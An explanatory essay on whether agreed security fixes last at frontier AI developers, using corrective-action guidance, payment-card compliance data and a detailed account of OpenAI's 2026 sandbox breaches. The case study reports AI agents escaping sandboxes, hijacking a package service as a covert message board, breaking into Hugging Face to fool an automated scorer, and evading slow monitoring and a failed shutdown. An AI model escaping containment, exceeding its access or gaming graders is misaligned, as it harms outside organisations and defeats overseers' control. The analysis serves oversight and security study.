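# Whether agreed security fixes last at frontier AI developers

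## How AI developers come to agree on security fixes

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies learn of security problems when intruders break in, when auditors find gaps in their defences, and occasionally when their own engineers discover a flaw by accident. The company usually promises to fix the problem, and then has to keep that promise through staff changes, reorganisations and several generations of models.

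When an AI developer publishes a list of security fixes after a break-in, the list describes the fixes as they stood at the time, so readers can't use it to tell whether they all still work a year later. Staff may know, or may assume that somebody else does. A customer who asks will probably get a reassuring letter. OpenAI published such a list, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), after its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's systems. It mixes finished work with work under way and work that OpenAI had only planned.

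Each item on such a list is a corrective commitment, which is a promise to fix a known weakness. The company may make this promise to itself, a customer, a regulator, a court or the public. A finding is a weakness that an audit, inspection or incident review has recorded. A control is the safeguard meant to fix it, such as a network block or a rule that two people must approve an action.

### What a developer protects, and from whom

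Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, get most of the attention. RAND, a US research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and changing passwords afterwards does not undo the theft. Training methods are harder to protect because people can share them in a chat message or carry them in memory. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, but apparently did not reach training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Customer data needs the same protection as at any software company.

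Developers also train and test their models in research systems, which hold versions that are never sold. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists some of them: versions without safety guardrails, which staff use in evaluations, and versions trained to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. A thief might well prefer one of these to the public product.

Outside attackers range from lone hackers to intelligence services, and a defence that stops the former may do nothing against the latter. The essay places developers at about level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states, though this is the essayist's estimate and not an audit result. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), a commentary, refers to extensive evidence of persistent Chinese efforts to steal intellectual property, including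 from firms building frontier AI. Rivals can also take some of what they want without breaking in. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned of "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model gains capabilities from the stronger one without its safeguards, and securing the weights doesn't prevent this.

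Insiders include contractors as well as employees. In April 2026, according to press reports that the essay cites, a group of unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

Since 2026, developers have also had to protect themselves and others from their own AI agents. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. OpenAI's models also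 caused trouble at outside testers. OpenAI reported that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. Some of the systems that need fixing therefore belong to other organisations, so a developer that promises to fix its test environments is also making a promise about its partners' systems.

### One finding from discovery to re-check

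Government bodies have written detailed instructions for what should happen to a finding. The US Department of Energy's *Corrective Action Program Guide* (2006) is advice for the department's own sites and contractors. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health insurance programmes, has a handbook for weaknesses in its computer systems. Neither applies to AI developers. The example below uses both documents to follow an invented finding from start to finish.

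On 3 March a hired tester discovers that an account created for nightly backups can read the weights of an unreleased model. About two hundred engineers can log in as that account. The company requires two people to approve any access to weights, but access through this account needs no approval. The tester reports the weakness, and the security team rates it "high". The CMS timetable allows 15 days to fix a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one, counted from when someone identifies the weakness, not from when someone writes a plan to fix it. The company therefore has until 2 April.

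A proper repair will take weeks, so on the first evening the security team cuts the number of users with access from two hundred to four and sets an alarm on every read. The Department of Energy wants interim measures like these in the written plan, with their start dates. One reason to write them down is that when a stopgap works tolerably well, people feel less pressure to make the proper repair and start to treat the stopgap as permanent.

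The next step is root cause analysis. The department distinguishes causes that directly produced the problem, causes that made it more likely, and the root cause, whose correction would prevent this finding and similar ones. In the invented case, an engineer had given the account too much access because the backups kept failing. The mistake was easy to miss because nobody reviewed accounts that belong to programs. The root cause was the company's decision to build its two-person rule into the login tool for humans, which programs never use. If the company repairs only the backup account, the next program account will have the same weakness.

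CMS requires this analysis before a weakness goes into the plan. Practice can be less strict. Slides from EFCOG, a group of the Energy Department's contractors, describe firms that typically documented causes months to more than a year after identifying the problem. One contractor rated a near miss from a falling object lower than its own procedures required, and so used weaker methods to analyse it. Two more near misses followed within three months. This example concerns workplace safety, but the order of events would be the same with a stolen password.

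The corrective action plan is where the promise takes its final form. The company commits to three things:

- to strip the backup account of its access;
- to extend the two-person rule to program accounts;
- to search all existing program accounts for the same fault.

The department advises giving each action a single responsible person, a completion date and a deliverable that can serve as evidence. The senior manager who controls the money and the staff should approve the whole plan, because a security engineer can promise little when another department must pay for the work.

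The wording of a fix also matters. The CMS handbook has a worked example in which a scanner misses part of a network. It gives "Ensure vulnerability scanning covers the entire environment", with a date, as an example of what not to write. The acceptable version has five dated steps, from reviewing the inventory to running a scan and comparing its output with the updated inventory. An outsider could check whether those steps were done, but would have to take the first version on trust. Published plans often fall between the two. For example, OpenAI's technical report on the July breach lists several tools under "Changes made" that the company was still developing.

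If the second action is unfinished after 2 April, CMS changes its status to "Delayed", and the owner has to enter a justification and a new estimate. Nobody can overwrite the original date once CMS has reported it. Without that date on file, a fix that arrived five months late would look punctual. The Energy Department would let only the manager who approved the plan grant an extension. Delay is a common risk in this phase, which the department's guide describes as the longest and most tedious, when other pressing business draws attention away.

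Sometimes the owner asks for an exemption, which is permission to leave things as they are. CMS grants exemptions in rare cases and reviews them at least once a year. An order that the Department of Energy replaced in August 2026 required each exemption to state its duration and any compensating measures.

Closure is the administrative step of marking a finding as resolved. Who may close a finding depends on the stakes. At CMS, the system's own security officer closes low and moderate findings, subject to spot checks, and a separate risk adviser closes high and critical ones. Findings from a penetration test stay open until the testers have tried again. This last rule requires verification, in which someone other than the control's owner checks that it exists, works and covers what it should. In the invented company, the backup engineer could honestly close the ticket in April, having removed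 the access. When the testers return, they find the old route shut, but they also find that a program account somebody created in the meantime can read the weights.

After another month of work, the second test succeeds and the company marks the finding permanently closed in its tracker. The Energy Department also recommends an effectiveness review, for instance six months after the last action, by people independent of both the finding and the fix. The reviewers should check whether all the actions *together* fixed the problem, since each can work as designed while the weakness remains. In the invented company, they arrive in November and find the two-person rule working on the old storage system, but the newest model is stored on a different one.

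The department says failing to check whether corrective actions worked is one of the most frequently cited weaknesses in its field. Its examples are the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In both cases, by the department's account, people had reported the problems and taken corrective actions, but nobody had checked whether those actions worked.

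AI developers sometimes revisit past incidents. Anthropic ran two newer models through a simulated copy of one of its incidents and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, though still at rates it called concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the setting was a simulation, so the result is hard to apply to real systems. Anthropic was also checking its own work.

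### Who holds the promise

If a fix lapses, what happens next depends on who was entitled to expect it.

The company itself has the strongest tools for enforcing an agreed fix, since it can stop a project, move staff and money, or dismiss a manager without asking anyone. But the executives who set a deadline can extend it or declare it met. OpenAI (2026) placed its review of the July incident under its own Safety and Security Committee and brought in external advisers. This separates the reviewers somewhat from the people under review, but those who hold the company to its promise are still inside the company.

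A customer can refuse to buy or can leave, and a large customer can write audit rights and damages into the contract. Government guidance reproduced in Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.2* lets US federal agencies treat a supplier's plan of action as a critical input when they decide whether to sign, even if the plan has not been completed.

Governments can make security plans binding when they contract out dangerous work. Under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), a contractor that breaks the rules on classified matter or nuclear material may face civil penalties. The contractor drafts a site security plan, which has the force of a departmental order once the responsible federal official approves it, and the government can then punish a breach. An AI developer comes under terms like these only if it takes on that kind of contract.

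A regulator can require security fixes without a contract, but only if a statute gives it that power. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a US regulator for AI security might respond when a developer fails to comply. It might demand a corrective action plan, impose rising penalties, suspend operations or publish the failure. No such regulator exists in that form, but California has a narrower law. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such published policies, eleven of which covered the security of model weights. All twelve policies also provided for their own revision, so developers keep a good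 deal of control over what they have promised.

A court can order a developer to make the fixes after a lawsuit or as part of a settlement. A developer that disobeys the order can be fined for contempt, which gives it a stronger reason to comply than a promise in a blog post would.

The public has the weakest position. People can complain, vote, or cancel a subscription, but they can't inspect a server, and they can hold a company only to promises they have heard of. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 forum breach, but not the public. Mitch and colleagues rate self-regulation low for both the security it achieves and the likelihood of compliance. They based these judgements on seven existing compliance regimes and a set of interviews, not on measurements of AI companies.

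### Why older institutions come into it

Outsiders can follow security fixes at a nuclear weapons laboratory or a space agency over a decade because public auditors track them, but nobody can yet do this for an AI developer. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the Energy Department had closed 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations and that its inspector general added 79 new ones in the same year. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) places frontier AI in the same "security-critical" class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology. Meserole, who speaks for the developers' own association, says that securing AI depends largely on long-established practices.

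The comparison has limits. AI developers are private and fast-growing (investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026), and few binding security rules apply to them. Their systems also change much faster than a laboratory vault does. OpenAI announced one specialised cybersecurity model in April 2026 and its successor three weeks later, so by the time a six-month review is due, the system the company promised to fix may no longer be in use.

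## What it means for a fix to last

A security fix is durable if it keeps working across the whole scope the company promised. Nobody can judge that on the day the company closes the finding. Someone has to check later whether the control still exists, whether it works, whether it covers everything the company promised, and whether it is still enough against the attackers of that time. If the control fails any of these checks, the fix either has not lasted or was never fully in place.

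The payments industry has real examples. Companies that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a long list of security rules, and show every year that they comply. Verizon, the US telecoms company, employs some of the assessors who inspect these companies and has published results since 2010.

### The four questions in practice

An engineer can usually confirm that a control exists by looking at the settings, but has to test it to find out whether it works. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) mentions organisations that had modern firewalls but weren't using their ability to tell one application's traffic from another's, a problem that a list of equipment would not have revealed.

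To check scope, a company needs a complete list of its systems, and many companies don't have one. Verizon's assessors regularly met companies that had counted the virtual server handling payments but left out the hypervisor, the software that runs it. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, 27.7% of the organisations assessed in 2023 failed the rule on keeping an inventory of the systems the standard covers.

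A control can also exist, work as designed and cover everything it should, and still be too weak. In February 2015 the body that maintains the standard announced that it would ban SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic, however well a company had set it up. Companies had until June 2018 to replace it, according to Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016).

The same body's guidance, as Verizon summarises it, is to monitor whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and meeting the desired outcome". That wording leaves out scope, which was the problem at the invented company in the previous section, where the two-person rule worked but only on the old storage system.

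### Different ways to fall short

Non-delivery means the company never fully put the promised fix in place. A relapse means the fix was in place and then stopped working, or people stopped applying it. An exemption is permission to go without the control for a named system, group or period. A revision is an openly made change to the promise itself. Recurrence means the same kind of failure happens again, whether or not the earlier fix lapsed.

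We can test these terms on the invented company. In April it blocked the backup account from accessing the model weights and promised to extend the two-person rule to all program accounts.

Suppose the backups start failing in September, and an engineer restores the account's old access for a weekend but forgets to revoke it. This is a relapse, because the same hole is open again. If a thief uses it to copy the weights in October, the company also has a recurrence.

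Now suppose that the April change never reached the server, because an update failed and the engineer closed the ticket without checking. In September the account is open, as before, but this time because the fix was never applied. The company could distinguish the two cases only with a test result from April. If it closes findings without verifying the fixes, it may never learn whether they failed to take effect or were later undone.

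A new hole of the same type is harder to classify. Suppose the backup account stays shut, but another team creates an account for its testing tool, and a thief reads the weights through that account. This is a recurrence, but whether the company also broke its promise depends on the wording. If it had promised only to repair the backup account, the fix lasted but was too narrow. But this company promised to cover all program accounts. If the rule never applied to new accounts, that is non-delivery, and if it applied for a few months and then stopped, that is a relapse.

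A fix can also stay in place but stop working as attackers become more capable. For example, the second person might approve each request by phone after recognising the colleague's voice. Even if staff follow this rule every time and for every account, cheap voice cloning would let a single thief impersonate the colleague. "Relapse" would be the wrong word for this, because staff would still be following the rule. The company would have kept a promise of "a second approval by phone", but not a promise that no one person could get at the weights.

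Whether skipping a fix under an exemption counts as a relapse depends on the exemption's dates. The company might let its training team skip the second approval for six weeks before a launch. During those weeks the team is breaking no rule, although the weights are less safe than they were. If the team is still skipping the approval in week seven without a new permission, that is a relapse. The card standard has a stricter arrangement called a compensating control. A company that can't meet a rule for a sound technical or business reason may use a substitute that protects at least as well, but it must check every year that the reason still holds. An accepted substitute counts as compliance, and about a quarter of the organisations in Verizon's 2023 data used at least one.

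Finally, the company might announce that from January the two-person rule will apply only to its most capable models. That is a revision, whether or not it is legitimate, and outsiders can at least see it and object. If the company switched the rule off for older models without telling anyone, that would be a relapse, even though it was deliberate. The card standard has also been revised openly. Its version 4.0.1 returned to an older wording under which the 30-day deadline for installing security updates covers only critical weaknesses. A company that took 40 days to install an update for a lesser weakness could therefore go from breaking the rule to obeying it without changing what it does.

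### Twenty controls over one year

A plan can be very unlikely to survive intact even when each of its controls is fairly reliable. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate this.

If a plan has 20 controls, and each has a 5% chance of lapsing unnoticed in any quarter, independently of the others, then each control has a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of lasting the year. On average, 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 3.7, of the controls will have lapsed by the end of the year. All 20 controls must get through four quarters for the whole plan to hold, and the chance of that is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. To raise it to 90% through better controls alone, the company would have to cut each control's risk of lapsing from 5% to about 0.13% a quarter.

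Regular checking probably takes less work. Suppose somebody tests all 20 controls at the end of every quarter and restores any that have lapsed. Just before the year's last check, only that quarter's lapses remain. If each control has a 5% chance of lapsing in a quarter, one control is down on average at that point, and the chance that all 20 are working is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An auditor who arrives the day before the check would therefore find at least one fault nearly two times out of three, while one who arrives the morning after would find all 20 working.

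The result changes a lot when lapses share a cause, such as a budget cut. Suppose each quarter has a 10% chance of a cut, and controls lapse only when there is a cut, each with a 50% chance. Each control still has a 5% risk per quarter, and without checks the average after a year is still 3.7 lapsed controls. But the chance that all 20 controls last the year is now about 66%, because most years have no cut. In the remaining third of years, an average of about 11 of the 20 lapse. A company could go several years without a lapse and wrongly conclude that its controls were reliable.

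Shared causes are especially bad for layered defences. If an intruder must get past three particular controls, the chance that all three are down after one quarter is 1 in 8,000 when lapses are independent (0.05³), but 1 in 80 when the budget cut causes them (0.1 × 0.5³). The same cut might also end the quarterly checks, and then nobody would restore the lapsed controls.

### How long card-data companies stayed compliant

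Verizon measures something close to this. An assessor does an interim check some months before a company's formal yearly assessment and records whether every applicable control is in place. Nearly all the companies had passed a formal assessment before, so a failure at the interim check usually means that a control has lapsed since. The table gives the share of companies that passed in full and the average share of controls that were missing or failing, which Verizon calls the control gap.

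| Year of check | Fully compliant | Average control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In the three years before the table starts, Verizon recorded shares of 7.5% (2012), 11.1% (2013) and 20.0% (2014). The 2015 result is uncertain, since Verizon first published it as 37.1%. Verizon does not seem to have published an edition with data from after 2023. Figures from any such edition won't be directly comparable, because assessors moved to a new version of the standard in 2024.

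The cleanest measure of relapse comes from the 2015 edition, for which Verizon selected companies that had passed a formal assessment and then had an interim one, typically about nine months later. Only 28.6% were still fully compliant. The other 71.4% were not necessarily easy to breach, because failing one test means failing the whole assessment, and a company can fail a test over an out-of-date document as well as a broken firewall.

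Outsiders would not see most of these failures. A company that fails the interim check repairs the faults, which took 90 days on average in Verizon's 2015 data, and then has its formal assessment. It can therefore pass every yearly assessment while failing every interim check.

These figures may not apply to other companies. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years, Verizon Reports* describes most of Verizon's clients as Fortune 500 companies or other large merchants, a group that has traditionally complied best. Smaller companies may well do worse. On the other hand, Verizon sells advice on staying compliant, so its business could benefit from bleak results. Verizon doesn't know what share of the world's assessments it sees, and it accepts that its data are biased. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, has said that it doesn't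 enforce compliance and has no view of the survey results, so it can't serve as a check on them.

The trend is less certain than the general level because the sample kept changing. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019), which covers 302 assessments from 2018, was the first edition to include data from other assessors. Those assessors' clients did worse than Verizon's own. In the same year, 69.6% of organisations in the Asia-Pacific region were fully compliant, against 20.4% in the Americas, so a shift in the regional mix alone could change the overall figure substantially. The pandemic then reduced the number of assessments, and Verizon considers its own 2021 analysis not reliable enough.

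The sharp drop in 2023 also rests on few companies. Verizon doesn't state how many, but its percentages fit nine fully compliant companies out of about 63 in 2023, and eleven out of about 34 in 2022. With nine out of 63, the usual margin of error runs from about 8% to 25%. Verizon thinks the extra work of moving to the new standard probably contributed to the fall. The last row of the table is therefore weak evidence that companies in general had suddenly become careless. But in eleven of the twelve years from 2012 to 2023, no more than about half of the companies passed in full, and the best year reached only 55.4%.

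The table also allows a rough test of whether lapses are independent. The version of the standard in force in 2023 had 79 controls, and on average 4.5% of them were missing or failing. If those failures had occurred at random, about 2.6% of companies would have had none (0.955⁷⁹). The actual share was 14.3%, so failures were concentrated in some companies. A shared cause inside a company, such as a budget cut, would produce this pattern, but so would lasting differences between well-run and badly run companies. The data can't separate these two explanations.

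Failures were much more bunched in 2016. The average gap was 5.8%, wider than in 2023, yet 55.4% of companies had no failures. The companies that did fail must have been missing an average of roughly 13% of their controls, against about 5% in 2023. Neither column of the table is therefore enough by itself, because a low pass rate may reflect only small lapses at many companies, and a high one is possible even when a few companies have serious failures.

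Some evidence suggests that the lapses help thieves. In 2014, 71% of the companies that Verizon assessed met the standard's firewall rules, but only 27% of companies that had suffered a breach had met them when it happened. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and investigators who already know about a break-in look harder for faults, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the firewalls.

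In the illustration, a quarterly check raised the chance of a fully working plan from 1.7% to 36%. The card standard requires such checks, including quarterly scans for weaknesses, but of its twelve groups of rules, regular testing had the lowest share of fully compliant companies in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6% of organisations in Verizon's data met all the testing rules, and one in five could not show four outside scans in the previous twelve months.

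## Repeat failures: OpenAI before and after the July 2026 breach

OpenAI's breach of July 2026 has the fullest public record of any security failure at a frontier AI developer. The company found a problem in its test systems, fixed it and restarted the tests, and about a day later it had much the same problem again. It then published a dated account and a long list of new promises. In September another model got out of another closed environment. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it is detailed enough for a reader to ask, for each failure, whether an earlier fix had lapsed, had never been complete, or was too narrow from the start.

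### From the first notes to the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. The models work there as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Some tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many sandboxes had no internet connection, but Artifactory did.

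According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually turned into a message board. The agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The first repairs that OpenAI reports came in July.

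On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July.

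This time OpenAI acted quickly. Responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service, restricted the requests agents could send to it, and brought a rebuilt copy online. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

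At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity around Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July.

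### One hole or the whole class

The July repairs seem to have worked as designed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and on 9 July, agents tried and failed to regain administrator rights. They regained those rights only on 13 July, through a different flaw, and OpenAI describes the weakness behind the Hugging Face intrusion as separate and previously unknown. As far as the account shows, the patches held but the same kind of failure happened again, which makes it a recurrence rather than a relapse.

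A patch closes one flaw, but agents could connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory could connect to the internet. As long as both connections existed, any undiscovered flaw in Artifactory was a possible way out, and large programs usually have undiscovered flaws. To remove this class of vulnerability, OpenAI had to cut one of the connections. It could block the agents' access to Artifactory or block Artifactory's access to the internet, for example by loading it with packages in advance. With the second option, an agent that took over Artifactory would still be unable to reach the internet.

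On 20 July OpenAI cut the first connection by blocking the research sandboxes from using Artifactory. It later removed the service from that environment altogether, and for a time it denied all outbound traffic. After the patches of 5 and 6 July, the evaluations had restarted within a day or so. The stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", as OpenAI put it when it disclosed the breach, and some work stayed on hold for weeks. This slowdown helps to explain why the company had tried patching first.

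Cost may not be the whole explanation, because the people who ran the July response lacked information that others at the company had. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The internal team had seen it in use in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. In its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone turning either observation into a finding with an owner and a deadline. So the July team repaired the takeover it could see, much as the invented company in the earlier example might have repaired its one backup account and left the next account open.

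Leaving the hole open for six weeks may also have made the research model that drove the breach more inclined to look for other holes, a harm that a slow repair at a bank or a laboratory would not cause. The model was partly trained while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that, over one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a further finding that the training sometimes rewarded this probing.

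OpenAI's explanation of the breach relies on how unusual it was. The technical report attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their work. There is evidence for the first of these causes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

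Critics have focused on the monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged it inadequate and noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI's own statements support the critics. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring), but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says the current version of this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The flaw of 8 July was new, but the service, the message board and the unwanted internet access were all known to someone at OpenAI by then. In its blog post of 26 August, the company accepts that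 early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report of the same day it writes "could have".

METR and Redwood Research (2026), the latter an AI safety research organisation, mostly investigated the days from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents from training. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the events of May, which provide much of the evidence that failures recurred.

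### The August plan, sorted by its verbs

OpenAI divided its response into four areas: securing its research systems, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response. The table sorts the main promises from August by OpenAI's wording. "In force" covers measures the company described as done or currently required. "Under way" covers those described with phrases such as "is developing" or "are being deployed". "Intended" covers stated goals and anything OpenAI said it "will" do.

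| Area | In force | Under way | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research security | High-risk code runs in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls and without direct or indirect internet access | Narrower outbound access for all research clusters; isolating or replacing shared services; a tool to halt evaluations by type | Broad automated tests for weaknesses in software, services and settings |
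| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors on tool-using training and evaluations of the strongest models; severe alerts page staff day and night | Automatic termination when paged staff don't respond | Monitors on all work in which a model has tools; fully automatic shutdown in severe cases |
| Alignment | A new test of whether models attack the systems around them | Training to stop safely at impossible tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions; thresholds for intervening in a run | None listed separately |
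| Incident response | No finished item in the technical report | A framework for when to escalate | A protocol naming who must respond and who may stop or restart a run |

Incident response was the least finished area, although several of the mistakes before the breach were made there. On-call staff had let a compromised run continue, and the leaders had not known what their colleagues had seen. The plan also gives no completion dates. Most of these items, as written, would not meet the standard in the Medicare agency's handbook, which calls for dated steps.

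Two of the promises do contain numbers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

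An outsider could check both rules by comparing when the monitors detected the activity, when the alert went out and when the run stopped, but only if OpenAI publishes those times. The alert goal also doesn't cover escapes that the monitors miss entirely, because the clock starts only when they detect something.

The available evidence on alignment comes from a test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company built a simulation from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. Its successor, Astra, never did. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that led to the intrusion, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra's result provides little evidence about the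 experimental models that OpenAI never releases.

One of those experimental models led the July intrusion. OpenAI said in its July announcement that the models were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. But METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers by then, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The plan includes training models to report that a task is impossible, which might remove that reason for attacking, whereas hiding the answers better would not have.

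### The first pause in training

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

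Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. It is less clear how much the breach contributed to the pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had another reason to slow down, because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which by Forlini's account already committed the company to pausing development at that level.

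On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the largest run remained on hold. Two days later it restarted the run, having by its own account put its new safety and security requirements in place, but it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI itself decided that the requirements were in place.

### The escape of 20 September

Twenty-three days after that restart, an internal research model escaped from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its searches failed, it looked for a way out, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It asked a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

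According to times OpenAI published and DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reported, the model got its first outside answer at 09:50. The monitoring system issued a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run continued until 12:34. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run much sooner but failed, so someone had to stop it by hand.

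OpenAI met its August goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes, as the alert came after 12. Its August rule on pausing required a pause by 10:32 unless the responders had established that the alert was a false alarm, and the pause came about two hours after that. On the published times, OpenAI seems to have broken this rule a month after announcing it.

The failed shutdown is harder to classify as a relapse or a non-delivery. OpenAI was still working on automatic termination in August, and some version of it existed by 20 September. If it had stopped a run in an earlier drill, its failure was a relapse. Without a record of such a drill, non-delivery seems the safer description.

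In the September escape, as in the earlier breach, a model in a closed environment reached the internet by an indirect route. Whether a fix had lapsed depends on when the gap appeared. OpenAI's August report described high-risk work as already behind two separate layers of network controls. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which would be enough to stop this route, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Either OpenAI had not classed this run as high-risk, or the August layers did not cover the route. Both would suggest that the fix never covered everything it needed to. But later reports blamed a configuration error, and if someone introduced that error after August, a working control had stopped working. The August report had described how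 several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap in production environments, which change quickly.

OpenAI's review then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same general route. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system had not rated all of them at the expected severity. Reviewers had also sometimes assumed that an agent had not got out if it had not found what it was looking for. This weakens the good result of a 12-minute alert, because the duty to pause applies only when the system rates an event as severe.

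Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) called the September incident the second sandbox escape in three months in its headline. If anything, that count is low, because OpenAI's own dates make September at least the third escape, after one in May and another in July that followed the repairs. However, the September agent questioned a chatbot, whereas the July agents took over parts of another company. In July, eleven days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that exposed it. OpenAI had plainly become better at detecting escapes by September, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

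### The second pause and the October tests

OpenAI said publicly that its safety case had rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the first assumption proved false, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It will not resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run from scratch.

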